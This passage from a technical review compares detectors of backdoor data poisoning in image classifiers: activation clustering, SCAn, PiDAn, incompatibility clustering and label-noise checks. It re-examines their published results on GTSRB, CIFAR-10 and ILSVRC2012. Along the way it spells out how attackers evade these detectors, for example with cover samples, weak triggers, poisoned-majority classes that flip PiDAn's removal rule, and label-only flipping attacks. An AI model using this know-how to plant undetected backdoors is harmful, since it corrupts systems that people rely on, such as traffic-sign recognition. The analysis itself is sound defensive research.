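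In two further tests, the attacker knew about RPP. One attacker added cover samples with noisy triggers, and RPP's TPR was 90.0% on balanced data and 59.7% at ρ = 200. The other used a weaker trigger and raised the global poisoning rate to 10% to keep the backdoor working. In balanced CIFAR-10, that rate means half of the target class is poisoned, so poisoned and clean images tie when ranked by distance from the class mean. RPP still found 99.7% of the poisoned images, with an FPR of 15.9%. At ρ = 200, it found 46.5%.

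## Clustering experiments on GTSRB and ILSVRC2012

A detector that compares images within a class has to determine whether the class contains poisoned images and, if so, which ones. Activation clustering, SCAn and PiDAn each split a class into two groups and use the split for both tasks, but a method can be good at one task and poor at the other.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced the simplest of these methods. (They are not the group behind the blended attack.) It works as follows:

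1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, and sort them by label.
3. Within each label, compress the activations to 10 numbers per image with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
4. Split the compressed vectors into two clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearer of two centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points.
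5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the last step is to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. The quickest rule compares cluster sizes, since a clean class tends to split about evenly while a class with 15% poison splits 15 to 85. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A score above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 suggests two real groups. The slowest rule, exclusionary reclassification, retrains the network without one cluster and then uses it to classify the images left out. The retrained network mostly gives clean images their existing label, but it classifies stop signs labelled "speed limit" as stop signs.

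In the original tests, clustering separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly on MNIST with 10%, 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned. On a five-class set of U.S. traffic signs, it made no mistakes at 15% or 33%. Clustering the raw pixels of MNIST at 10% was only 58.6% accurate, so the network's representation matters here too.

The quick rules, based on cluster size and silhouette score, were less reliable. Some clean digit classes split 30 to 70, almost the same as a poisoned class of warning signs, which split 29 to 71. The silhouette score of that warning-sign class was 0.09 both with and without poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recommend exclusionary reclassification, which told poisoned from clean in all ten classes they examined. But it requires retraining a model for each suspect cluster, which seems impractical for the thousand classes of ILSVRC2012. It would also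 work poorly against clean-label attacks, where a poisoned image still looks like its label.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, also expect activation clustering to do poorly when poisoned images are a small part of the class, because K-means works poorly on clusters of very unequal size. The original image tests don't settle this, because they don't go below about 10% poisoning. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor in the traffic signs with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, but Tran and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10 with about 5%.

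### SCAn

Activation clustering works best when the trigger dominates an image's representation. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found that it does in ordinary backdoors. They added a trigger to 200 GTSRB images from a single class, 0.5% of the data, and relabelled them as the target class. The trained model then classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target. TaCT's cover samples reduce the trigger's effect on classes other than the source. With 2% attack images and only 0.1% cover samples, the trigger worked on 97% of source-class images but on 12.1% of the others.

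Activation clustering caught 95% of infected classes without flagging any clean ones against ordinary backdoors, but it had to flag 77.5% of clean classes to catch the same share against TaCT on GTSRB.

Tang and colleagues' answer was SCAn, the statistical contamination analyzer. It treats each representation as a sum r = μ + ε, where μ is common to all images of one kind and ε is variation from pose, lighting and the like. The central assumption is that ε has the same distribution in every class. Stop signs and speed-limit signs should tilt, blur and darken in much the same ways, so the defender can learn the covariance of ε from a small clean set spread over all classes. SCAn then proceeds in five steps:

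1. Compute representations for the training images and the clean images.
2. Estimate S, the covariance of ε, from the clean images.
3. Use S to estimate the common part μ of each class, as if the class held only one kind of image.
4. Divide the class at random into two groups, compute their means, move each image to the group whose mean is nearer when S sets the scale of distance, and repeat until the groups settle.
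5. Measure how much better two groups fit the class than one. Flag the class if the improvement is far above the median class.

The improvement in the last step is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the images in the class, μ is the mean of the class and μⱼ is the mean of the image's own group. Tang and colleagues rescale J by its median and typical spread across classes and use e², about 7.4, as the threshold.

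With m poisoned images, n clean ones, a perfect split and d again for the difference between the group means, J works out as

J = mn/(m + n) · dᵀS⁻¹d.

The factor mn/(m + n) grows as the attacker adds poison. With 1,000 clean images, it is 91 for 100 poisoned images, 500 for 1,000 and 909 for 10,000. So if d stays the same, more poison makes the class easier to flag, even after poisoned images become the majority. This does not hold for SPECTRE, because it estimates covariance from the suspect class itself.

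J does not indicate which group is poisoned. When Tang and colleagues used SCAn to check incoming images one at a time, they treated the group that contained fewer of the verified clean images as poisoned.

The GTSRB tests used 1,376 infected models that covered all 43 target classes. SCAn detected 99% of the classes infected by TaCT and wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean ones. Another test ran TaCT on the full ILSVRC2012 with a ResNet50 network, using 2% attack images and 1% cover samples, and the target class stood out by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, 2% of ILSVRC2012 is about 25,600 images, some twenty times the size of the target class and far more than any one source class contains. Either the test reused images heavily or the percentage has another meaning. If the figure is right, the target class was about 95% poisoned, and the result agrees with the formula.

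With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets. Guo and colleagues also report that it fails when every poisoned image has its own trigger, probably because such images vary differently from clean ones.

### PiDAn

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, wanted a method for attacks in which the two groups overlap, the hidden-trigger attack above all. Their idea is that clean and poisoned representations lie close to different linear subspaces, meaning flat sheets through the origin, even when they don't form separate clusters. The method handles one class at a time:

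1. Take the last-layer representations of all images in the class. Scale each vector to unit length and centre the features with a few clean test images. Call the result X, with one column per image.
2. Find the directions in which the class varies most, and keep the leading k that together account for 95% of the variance. These directions form the columns of a matrix P.
3. Give every image a weight. The vector of weights a has length 1 and maximises aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa.
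4. Fit the weights with one Gaussian distribution and with a mixture of two, and compute J = −2 log(L₁/L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods of the two fits.
5. Convert J to an anomaly index, which is its distance from the median class divided by a robust measure of how much J differs between classes. Flag the class if J is above the median and the index exceeds a threshold, usually 3.
6. In a flagged class, split the weights into two clusters with k-means, and remove the smaller cluster as poisoned.

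The factor I − PPᵀ removes the part of a vector that lies along the leading directions. Wang and colleagues expect clean images to vary more than poisoned ones, so the leading directions should describe mostly clean variation, and what remains should reflect the poisoned images more. The best a is the top eigenvector of Xᵀ(I − PPᵀ)X, which takes one standard matrix computation to find.

If P comes from the same centred matrix X, then a gives each image's position along the (k + 1)th principal component of the class. Spectral signatures uses the first component, while PiDAn skips the first k and uses the next. Skipping components helps when lighting or pose accounts for the leading ones, but it could also discard the trigger if the trigger causes a lot of variation.

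On this reading, it is puzzling that the anomaly index on GTSRB stayed between 34.5 and 37.5 when the variance cutoff rose from 95% to 99%, because raising the cutoff changes k and therefore the component. Perhaps the code centres the data differently in steps 1 and 2, which could leave some of the gap between the poisoned and clean means in X for a range of values of k.

Wang and colleagues prove that similar images get similar weights. If two images have vectors with inner product ρ, their weights differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ)/λ), where λ is the top eigenvalue, reported as 15 to 30. But a typical weight in a class of 1,200 images is about 0.03, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless ρ is around 0.99. It also doesn't guarantee that clean and poisoned images get different weights, so the case for PiDAn depends on its experiments.

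### The test setup

For ILSVRC2012, Wang and colleagues drew 10 random pairs of source and target classes, with 800 genuine images in each of the 20 classes. Each attack added 400 poisoned images to one target class. The network was AlexNet, a design from 2012. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* had also added 400 poisoned images to 800 genuine ones, as the strongest setting in a series of two-class tests. That setting cut accuracy on source images carrying the trigger to 21%, compared with 61% for 50 poisoned images.

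The GTSRB experiment used all 43 classes, with 35,288 genuine images (90% of the usual training set) and 800 poisoned images. The network had six convolutional and two dense layers. The experiment covered only three attack pairs: stop sign to 60 speed limit, 30 speed limit to 80 speed limit, and no entry to yield.

The experiments applied hidden-trigger, TaCT and BadNets attacks to both datasets. The attacks succeeded 78.2%, 88.7% and 90.5% of the time, respectively, on ILSVRC2012, and 84.1%, 96.4% and 96.5% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

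### Finding the infected class

Each cell in the next table gives TPR, then FPR. TPR is the share of infected classes that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of clean classes that it flags. The number after activation clustering is its silhouette threshold, and the number after PiDAn is its anomaly threshold.

| Dataset and attack | Activation clustering, 0.10 | Activation clustering, 0.12 | Activation clustering, 0.15 | SCAn | PiDAn, 2 | PiDAn, 3 |
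|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC2012, hidden trigger | 50.0% / 39.5% | 5.0% / 20.1% | 0% / 0% | 83.0% / 6.8% | 92.0% / 13.2% | 88.0% / 2.1% |
| ILSVRC2012, TaCT | 50.0% / 38.4% | 10.0% / 21.6% | 0% / 0% | 96.0% / 5.3% | 98.0% / 12.6% | 98.0% / 2.1% |
| ILSVRC2012, BadNets | 51.0% / 38.4% | 8.0% / 19.5% | 3.0% / 2.6% | 100% / 4.2% | 100% / 12.1% | 100% / 1.6% |
| GTSRB, hidden trigger | 76.6% / 60.2% | 33.3% / 34.8% | 3.3% / 19.5% | 96.7% / 5.9% | 96.7% / 10.7% | 96.7% / 5.2% |
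| GTSRB, TaCT | 100% / 62.4% | 63.3% / 35.5% | 3.3% / 18.6% | 96.7% / 4.8% | 100% / 11.0% | 96.7% / 5.5% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 100% / 59.5% | 66.7% / 32.4% | 3.3% / 18.8% | 100% / 5.2% | 100% / 9.8% | 100% / 4.0% |

The TPRs vary in steps of 1 point on ILSVRC2012 and 3.3 points on GTSRB, which suggests 100 and 30 infected models per attack, respectively. The difference between 96.7% and 100% on GTSRB would then be a single model.

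PiDAn is only slightly better than SCAn at this task. The gap between the shares of clean classes they flag is never more than 4.7 points, and SCAn flagged fewer under TaCT on GTSRB, although Wang and colleagues write that SCAn flags many more. PiDAn has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 6 seconds on GTSRB and about 2 minutes on the ILSVRC2012 subset, compared with 9 minutes and 11 hours for SCAn.

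Activation clustering did badly. At a threshold of 0.12, it flagged clean ILSVRC2012 classes more often than infected ones. The silhouette scores of clean and infected classes both ranged from about 0.08 to 0.14, so no threshold could separate them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a similar overlap for backdoors that arise in training without an attacker. But Wang and colleagues' comparison is a little unfair to activation clustering, because they judged classes by the silhouette score rather than the reclassification rule its inventors preferred.

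The results also conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who tested activation clustering on GTSRB against ordinary backdoors and found no false alarms at a TPR of 99%. Wang and colleagues found an FPR of 59.5% at a TPR of 100% with BadNets, on a network of the same general design. Differences in triggers, source classes or training could each contribute, but neither paper explains a gap this large.

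Even a low FPR can lead to the removal of many clean images when a dataset has many classes. On GTSRB, a 5% FPR means that about two of the 42 clean classes are wrongly flagged per model. PiDAn then removes the smaller cluster from each flagged class, which could be nearly half of its images if the weights are symmetric. At the same rate on the full ILSVRC2012, about 50 clean classes would lose images.

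PiDAn also needs more clean images than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call the clean data "very limited". On ILSVRC2012, with clean images equal to 1% of each class (8 images), it found 82% of TaCT-infected classes and 81% of BadNets-infected ones. It needed 10%, or 80 images per class, to reach 98% and 100%. GTSRB was easier, with detection rates of at least 90% when clean images equalled 0.6% or more of each class.

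### Finding the poisoned images

The results in the next table are for a defender who already knows which class is infected. TPR is now the share of poisoned images in that class that are flagged as poisoned, and FPR is the share of clean images in it that are wrongly flagged.

| Dataset and attack | Activation clustering | SCAn | PiDAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC2012, hidden trigger | 74.6% / 10.1% | 64.8% / 33.4% | 95.8% / 4.4% |
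| ILSVRC2012, TaCT | 74.9% / 11.5% | 65.1% / 34.5% | 95.2% / 3.0% |
| ILSVRC2012, BadNets | 80.3% / 7.4% | 65.8% / 32.6% | 96.5% / 3.0% |
| GTSRB, hidden trigger | 82.4% / 12.6% | 33.1% / 51.5% | 97.7% / 12.0% |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 82.9% / 16.5% | 33.4% / 52.2% | 97.5% / 13.4% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 71.4% / 14.0% | 35.0% / 52.1% | 98.5% / 11.9% |

PiDAn performed best by a wide margin in these experiments. With the hidden trigger on ILSVRC2012, it found about 383 of the 400 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 35 of the 800 clean ones. Activation clustering missed about 100 poisoned images. On GTSRB, PiDAn's FPR was only 0.6 to 3.1 points lower than activation clustering's across the three attacks. PiDAn's FPR there was 12% to 13%, which is above the "less than 10%" in Wang and colleagues' conclusion.

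PiDAn misses 12% of the infected classes in the hidden-trigger test on ILSVRC2012, leaving all 400 poisoned images in the data each time. If the rates in the two tables are independent, together they imply that PiDAn removes about 84% of the poisoned images on average.

PiDAn's success is also odd because Wang and colleagues describe the images as hard to separate. They trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to tell poisoned from clean representations on three pairs of GTSRB classes. Even with the true answers to learn from, its accuracy was only 68% to 77%. But PiDAn's weights are a linear function of the vectors in X, so a linear classifier trained on the same vectors with the true answers should do about as well or better. The most likely explanation is that the support vector machine received only the leading principal components, which PiDAn discards.

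SCAn's figures are harder to believe. On GTSRB, it flagged a third of the poisoned images and half of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. Yet it used the same split to identify the infected class in at least 96.7% of models. In Tang and colleagues' own test on individual GTSRB images, SCAn had an FPR of 0.32% at a TPR of 95% against TaCT. Wang and colleagues may have used a weaker covariance estimate or, on GTSRB, flagged the wrong group. A larger comparison from 2026 includes another test of SCAn.

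### Spectral signatures and retraining

Wang and colleagues also tried spectral signatures, removing the 15% of each target class with the highest scores. They retrained the networks on the remaining images and, separately, on data cleaned with PiDAn. The table gives the range over class pairs, with the mean in brackets. The error on triggered images is an upper limit on the ASR, because it also counts images that the network assigns to a third class.

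| | ILSVRC2012, 10 pairs | GTSRB, 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images added | 400 | 800 |
| Poisoned images removed by spectral signatures | 0–174 (101) | 23–215 (114) |
| Error on triggered images, no defence | 71–93% (83%) | 71–97% (88%) |
| Error after spectral signatures | 55–97% (77%) | 76–94% (82%) |
| Error after PiDAn | 0–12% (5%) | 5–13% (9%) |

PiDAn removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect with little loss of accuracy. On ILSVRC2012, the retrained networks misclassified 7.4% to 7.9% of ordinary test images, up from 7.2% to 7.6% before, so an error of 5% on triggered images is about what a clean network would produce. The worst GTSRB result was for the pair 30 speed limit to 80 speed limit, whose signs look alike.

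Spectral signatures left most of the poisoned images in place, but on ILSVRC2012 this was unavoidable because the method removed only 15% of the target class. The class contained 1,200 images, so 180 were removed, and even a perfect ranking would have left 220 of the 400 poisoned images. For one pair, 174 of the 180 removed images were poisoned, which is an excellent ranking. Tran and colleagues' rule of removing 1.5 times the number of poisoned images would have removed 600.

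For other pairs, the ranking did worse than random removal. Removing 15% of the images at random would catch about 60 poisoned images on ILSVRC2012 and 120 on GTSRB. The method caught fewer on two of the ten ILSVRC2012 pairs and two of the three GTSRB pairs, and for one of these pairs it caught none. Its poor average therefore reflects both removing too few images and some failures of the ranking, of the kind that *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* had already found.

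### What happens at lower poisoning rates

Wang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images and plotted the anomaly index for each attack. The index was above the threshold of 3 in every setting once the poisoning rate exceeded 10%. At 5%, it was about 2, so PiDAn would miss the poisoned class. The attack success rate at that poisoning rate fell to 65% on ILSVRC2012 and 80% on GTSRB.

The poisoning rate is defined as the number of poisoned images divided by the number of "genuine training samples", which could mean all 16,000 genuine images in the ILSVRC2012 subset or only the 800 in the target class. At the same rate, the first reading gives 20 times as many poisoned images as the second.

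| Setting on ILSVRC2012 | Poisoned images | Global rate | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiments | 400 | 2.4% | 33% |
| 5% of all genuine images | 800 | 4.8% | 50% |
| 10% of all genuine images | 1,600 | 9.1% | 67% |
| 5% of the target class's genuine images | 40 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10% of the target class's genuine images | 80 | 0.5% | 9% |

Only the target-class reading fits the other results. If the rate referred to all genuine images, the main experiments would have a rate of 2.5%, below the point where detection fails, yet PiDAn found 88% to 100% of infected classes in them. The ASR also supports the target-class reading. It rises with the number of poisoned images and was 78% to 91% with 400 of them on ILSVRC2012, so an ASR of 65% implies fewer than 400, whereas 5% of all genuine images would be 800. The same argument applies to GTSRB, where 5% of all genuine images would be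 1,764, more than twice the number of poisoned images in the main experiments.

PiDAn therefore starts to fail when the number of poisoned images is somewhere between 5% and 10% of the number of clean images in their class. In a full-sized ILSVRC2012 class, 5% is about 64 images, or 0.005% of the training set. Failure at low poisoning rates agrees with the two-group model, in which a small group adds little variance to the class.

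Wang and colleagues play down this failure, arguing that dangerous backdoors usually have an ASR above 95%. By that standard, none of their own ILSVRC2012 attacks was dangerous either. But a backdoor that made a car misread a stop sign 80% of the time would still be a serious fault.

### When the poisoned images are the majority

PiDAn keeps the larger of the two clusters. In the main ILSVRC2012 experiments, the larger cluster was the clean one, because each target class had 800 clean images and 400 poisoned ones. Wang and colleagues did not test a class with more poisoned than clean images.

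Suppose the attacker adds 1,600 poisoned images to the 800 clean ones, and PiDAn separates them as well as in the hidden-trigger test. One cluster then contains 95.8% of the poisoned images and 4.4% of the clean ones, or about 1,568 images, and the other contains about 832. The rule removes the smaller cluster, which holds 765 clean images and 67 poisoned ones, so the TPR drops to 4% and the FPR rises to 96%. The retrained network would learn the target class almost entirely from poisoned images.

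The rule reverses at about 800 poisoned images, just under 5% of all images in the 20-class subset. The equivalent rate in the full ILSVRC2012 is about 0.1%. GTSRB's rare signs are even more vulnerable. PiDAn's tests added 800 poisoned images to each target class, and in a class with 200 genuine images, that many would make up 80% of the class.

An attacker who wants a reliable hidden-trigger backdoor in a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would probably need more poisoned images than clean ones in the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* fine-tuned such a classifier, and the ASR was only 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63% with 1,000, which is close to the number of clean images in a class.

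The choice of P could also be worse, since the leading directions would then describe mostly poisoned images. The test for two Gaussians might still flag the class, because the class would still contain two groups, whichever was larger. PiDAn could then identify the poisoned class correctly but delete its clean images instead of the poisoned ones.

Other methods avoid the size rule. A defender with clean images for centring could check which cluster those images resemble, much as SCAn does when it checks incoming images. Guo and colleagues describe Cluster Impurity, which blurs the images in each cluster and looks for changed predictions. It can work with a poisoned majority, but only if the poisoned images are mislabelled and blurring destroys the trigger. Their own method takes the difference between a cluster's average representation and that of clean images with the same label, then adds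 it to clean representations from other classes. If this changes most of their predictions to the cluster's label, the cluster is probably poisoned, whatever its size.

### How far the PiDAn results extend

The ILSVRC2012 experiments use AlexNet and only 20 of the dataset's 1,000 classes, so they do not show how PiDAn performs on the full dataset or on a modern network. A deeper network may represent poisoned images differently, and a thousand classes give many more chances for a false alarm. The GTSRB experiments check every class for false alarms but use only three as targets, and the random triggers do not make up for so few pairs.

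In this setup, PiDAn still worked when the attack was varied. On GTSRB, the anomaly index stayed above 10 for triggers from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels and for five trigger positions. It stayed above 3 when the poisoned images came from up to 42 source classes. In another test, the attacker trained the network to make poisoned and clean representations alike. PiDAn still flagged the poisoned class, and the network lost much of its accuracy. This attack requires control of the training process, which someone who only contributes images does not have.

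No other group appears to have replicated PiDAn. The evidence that it finds poisoned images better than the other detectors therefore comes from one group's experiments, in which the results for the SCAn baseline differ sharply from SCAn's original results.

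## Label-noise methods tested on backdoor data

A detector that clusters the images within one class can mistake the clean group for the poisoned one once poisoned images are the majority. In a dirty-label attack, the other classes provide more evidence, because a stop sign labelled "60 speed limit" still looks like the correctly labelled stop signs, whatever else is in the speed-limit class. Label-noise methods look for such mismatches between image and label. Researchers developed them to find human annotators' mistakes, and several groups have since tried them on poisoned data.

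### How the methods find wrong labels

The oldest approach compares an image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. A network turns every image into a vector, and the score is

d = (neighbours with a different label) / k,

where k is the number of neighbours checked. Deep k-NN, which Peri, Gupta and colleagues published in 2020, flags an image when its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours.

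A class-average test compares each image with one mean vector per class instead. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, scored an image with vector f and label y by

s = max(f·μ₁, …, f·μ_K) − f·μ_y,

where μ_c is the mean of the vectors labelled c and all vectors have length 1. The score is zero if the image fits its own class best and positive if another class fits better. Since mislabelled images shift the means, they also tried a trimmed version, which recomputes each mean after dropping the 20% of the class farthest from it.

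Confident Learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) looks for label errors using a classifier's predicted probabilities, obtained by cross-validation so that the classifier never predicts on an image it was trained on. The threshold for each class is the average probability the classifier gives that class on images with that label. An image labelled "cat" is a suspected error if its probability for "dog" reaches the threshold for "dog". With backdoor data, however, the training folds still contain other poisoned images. If the classifier learns the trigger from them, it will confidently predict the false label on a held-out poisoned image, and the label will look correct.

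All these tests suit dirty-label attacks. A clean-label attack leaves no wrong label to find, because a poisoned image of a frog is labelled "frog", its neighbours are probably frogs, and a classifier would classify it as one.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, take nearly the opposite view of Deep k-NN. They call it a strong baseline for clean-label attacks and say that it has no advantage when the attacker changes labels. The first claim makes sense for attacks that move an image's representation into another class, where the neighbours' labels differ from the image's own correct label. But their results give it limited support, since Deep k-NN found between 4% and 44% of 500 poisoned images in nine CIFAR-10 tests with attacks of roughly this kind. These attacks had no trigger and aimed to change the prediction for one particular test image. Whether the second claim holds depends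 on the network that produces the vectors, as the tests by Dey and Islam show.

### Incompatibility clustering on GTSRB

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, base their defence on what a model learns rather than on distances between images. Training on mislabelled stop signs should not help a model classify clean images, and training on clean images should not help it mislabel stop signs.

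To make this precise, they train a model on a random fraction of the combined sets S and T, and call its expected error on S ε(S|T). If T is empty, this is ε(S). T is incompatible with S if

ε(S) ≤ ε(S|T),

meaning that adding T does not help the model generalise to S. They prove that if a dataset consists of two groups whose subsets are all incompatible across the groups, the smallest subset with the lowest error comes entirely from one group. The reason is that the error of a mixed subset is a weighted average of its errors on the two parts. Each part does at least as well without the other, so one of the parts alone must match or beat the mixture.

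Searching every subset is impossible, so the practical algorithm, inverse self-paced learning, is an approximation. On GTSRB it works as follows:

1. Sample a quarter of each class from the current subset and train a model on the sample for a few epochs.
2. Compute the model's loss on all the images, smoothed over earlier rounds.
3. Make the images with the lowest loss the new subset. Repeat, shrinking the subset until it holds about a quarter of the dataset.
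4. Set this subset aside and run steps 1 to 3 on the remaining images, until there are four subsets.
5. Do all of this three times, and train one model on each of the 12 subsets.
6. Have the 12 models vote on every image. Keep an image if the most common prediction matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half of its class.

The last step checks labels by a vote among models trained on the subsets. If the subsets are pure and most of the data is clean, the models trained on clean subsets will outvote those trained on poisoned ones.

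Jin and colleagues used the smaller GTSRB training set of 26,640 images. In each one-to-one attack, they put a trigger on 5%, 10% or 20% of the images in a source class and relabelled those images as the target class. The next table covers attacks whose trigger is a patch of at most 3 × 3 pixels. Each cell gives the number of poisoned images missed, the number of clean images removed, and the ASR without and with the defence. The ASR counts only test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. Sign names follow the dataset's standard numbering.

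| Source → target | 5% of source class | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h → 50 km/h | 0; 628; 0% → 0% | 0; 591; 0% → 0% | 1; 558; 0% → 0% |
| 30 km/h → 50 km/h | 1; 327; 0.1% → 0% | 8; 430; 0.1% → 0% | 25; 418; 53.2% → 0.1% |
| 30 km/h → 20 km/h | 0; 582; 87.5% → 0% | 6; 460; 97.6% → 0% | 79; 569; 97.9% → 82.6% |
| 50 km/h → yield | 75; 269; 91.9% → 89.7% | 150; 366; 97.5% → 95.7% | 300; 472; 96.8% → 98.1% |
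| Keep right → 70 km/h | 69; 453; 1.6% → 4.9% | 138; 668; 3.0% → 2.3% | 276; 665; 9.3% → 30.1% |
| Wild animals → road narrows | 0; 616; 47.4% → 0% | 0; 553; 60.7% → 0% | 7; 643; 83.0% → 0% |
| No vehicles → bicycles | 7; 674; 0.5% → 0% | 10; 649; 0.5% → 0% | 74; 706; 0% → 0.5% |
| No passing → general caution | 2; 586; 61.9% → 0% | 2; 607; 96.9% → 0% | 26; 586; 98.8% → 0% |

Jin and colleagues count a defence as successful if the ASR ends below 1%, which happened in 17 of these 24 tests. But in eight tests, the ASR was already below 1% without a defence. The defence stopped nine of the 16 backdoors that worked: three of five at each of the lower rates and three of six at 20%.

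The defence failed on two pairs at every poisoning rate. For 50 km/h → yield, the missed counts are exactly 5%, 10% and 20% of 1,500, the size of the largest class, so the defence apparently missed every poisoned image. The counts for keep right → 70 km/h fit the same pattern for a class of 1,380. In both cases the poisoned images are a small share of the target class, so their share cannot be the cause. The cause may be the rule that keeps the half of each class with the lowest loss. Networks can learn a trigger quickly, so some other detectors treat unusually low loss as a sign of poison.

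The keep rule almost certainly explains the failure of 30 km/h → 20 km/h at the highest rate. The 20 km/h sign is one of the rarest in GTSRB and the 30 km/h sign one of the most common. Suppose they have 150 and 1,500 images, the smallest and largest class sizes in the dataset. Poisoned images then make up 33%, 50% and 67% of the 20 km/h class at the three rates. At 67%, the class has 300 poisoned and 150 clean images, and the defence must keep at least half of them, or 225. Even if it keeps every clean image, 75 poisoned ones remain, close to the observed 79. In general, if a class has m poisoned and n clean images, with m greater than n, the rule leaves at least (m − n)/2 poisoned images.

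The same attacks were easier to stop when the trigger was a larger 8 × 8 picture. The defence missed one poisoned image across all eight pairs at 5%, 13 at 10% and 743 at 20%. It stopped all six working backdoors at each of the two lower rates and five of seven at 20%. For 30 km/h → 20 km/h at 20%, it missed 80 images and the ASR was 0.6%, whereas with the small patch it missed 79 and the ASR was 82.6%. The number of missed images therefore poorly predicts the ASR when the triggers differ.

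False alarms did not rise steadily with the poisoning rate. With the small patch, the defence removed an average of 517, 541 and 577 clean images at the three rates, or about 2% of the training set. With the larger trigger, the averages were 349, 317 and 563. Clean accuracy stayed around 94%, about the same as for a model trained only on clean images.

### Correct labels and heavier poisoning

Jin and colleagues tested dirty-label and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same numbers of poisoned images (250, 500 or 1,000), so the results can be compared directly. The table gives the average number of poisoned images missed.

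| Poisoned images | Dirty-label patch, 8 class pairs | Clean-label, 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14 (6%) | 130 (52%) |
| 500 | 22 (4%) | 298 (60%) |
| 1,000 | 169 (17%) | 722 (72%) |

The jump in the middle column comes mostly from one pair of classes, birds relabelled as dogs, where the defence missed 981 of the 1,000 poisoned images. When poisoned images kept their correct labels, the defence missed more than half of them at every poisoning rate, as expected when there is no wrong label to detect.

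The ASR still ended below 1% in 41 of the 45 clean-label tests. Weak attacks explain part of this result, since only five of the 15 at the lowest poisoning rate worked without a defence. But the defence also seems to remove the most harmful images. In one attack on the horse class, 732 of 1,000 poisoned images remained after the defence, and the ASR was 0.4%. The same attack with 500 poisoned images and no defence had an ASR of 22.1%. A plausible explanation is that the perturbed images whose ordinary features are hardest to recognise are outvoted, and that these same images make a model rely on the trigger.

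In Khaddaj and colleagues' datamodel study, the same defence did worst against the plain clean-label attacks. If those images had no perturbation beyond the trigger, a model trained on clean subsets would have classified them correctly and voted to keep them.

Jin and colleagues also poisoned every class at once by moving the poisoned images' labels a fixed number of places along the list of classes. The poisoning rates for this attack are shares of the whole dataset. At 5%, the ASR was at most 0.1% for all four shifts tested. At 20%, or 10,000 images, the defence missed about 9,000 poisoned images for two of the shifts, leaving an ASR of 87% to 89%. For the other two, it missed fewer than 900 and stopped both backdoors. More poison therefore made failure more likely, but there was no single rate at which the method stopped working.

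They also tested Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 training images. All 16 attacks that poisoned 5% or 10% of the source class ended with an ASR below 1%. At 20%, three of eight attacks ended at 1% or higher. In two of these three, the defence missed more than 180 poisoned images, close to the roughly 190 that make up 20% of an average class. The defence also removed 495 to 642 clean images per test, about 5% to 7% of the training set. Results on ten classes are weak evidence of how the defence would perform on the full ILSVRC2012, where the voting models would have to learn a thousand classes from small subsets.

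### Checking labels with features that never saw them

Neighbour tests need a network to supply the vectors, and the obvious choice is a model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam tested whether the choice of network matters more than the test.

FLIP is an attack that changes labels but not the training images. On CIFAR-10, changing 1,500 labels (3%) caused a network to classify 99.7% of trucks with a faint wave pattern as deer, although no training image contained the pattern. A second attack caused dogs with the trigger to be classified as cats. Of the 1,500 labels it changed, 1,416 were on images of dogs, and 1,499 were changed to "cat".

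On the dog → cat data, the neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546 with vectors from the poisoned model, close to random guessing. It reached 0.967 with vectors from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, and 0.995 with vectors from a model of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on the correct labels. A defender could not use this last model, because training it requires the correct labels, but its result shows that vectors from a supervised classifier can reveal wrong labels. The test does poorly with the poisoned model because that model has learned to classify certain dogs as cats. It therefore represents them as cats, and comparing them with their neighbours makes the wrong label look correct.

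The next table gives average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of TPR. It depends more than AUROC does on the images ranked most suspicious. A random ranking would score 0.03. Each cell gives the score for truck → deer, then for dog → cat.

| Source of the vectors | Neighbour test | Trimmed class-average test |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the flipped labels | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
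| Smaller DINOv2 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| Larger DINOv2 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 |
| Model trained on correct labels | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

DINOv2 helps only tests that use the label. Within the "cat" class, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's vectors but 0.122 on DINOv2's. Dey and Islam interpret the DINOv2 split as uninformative about the poison, since the clusters held 47.7% and 52.3% of the images. But an uninformative split would give an AUROC of about 0.5. A value of 0.122 suggests that the clusters separated dogs from cats fairly well, but that the method, which treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, picked the wrong one.

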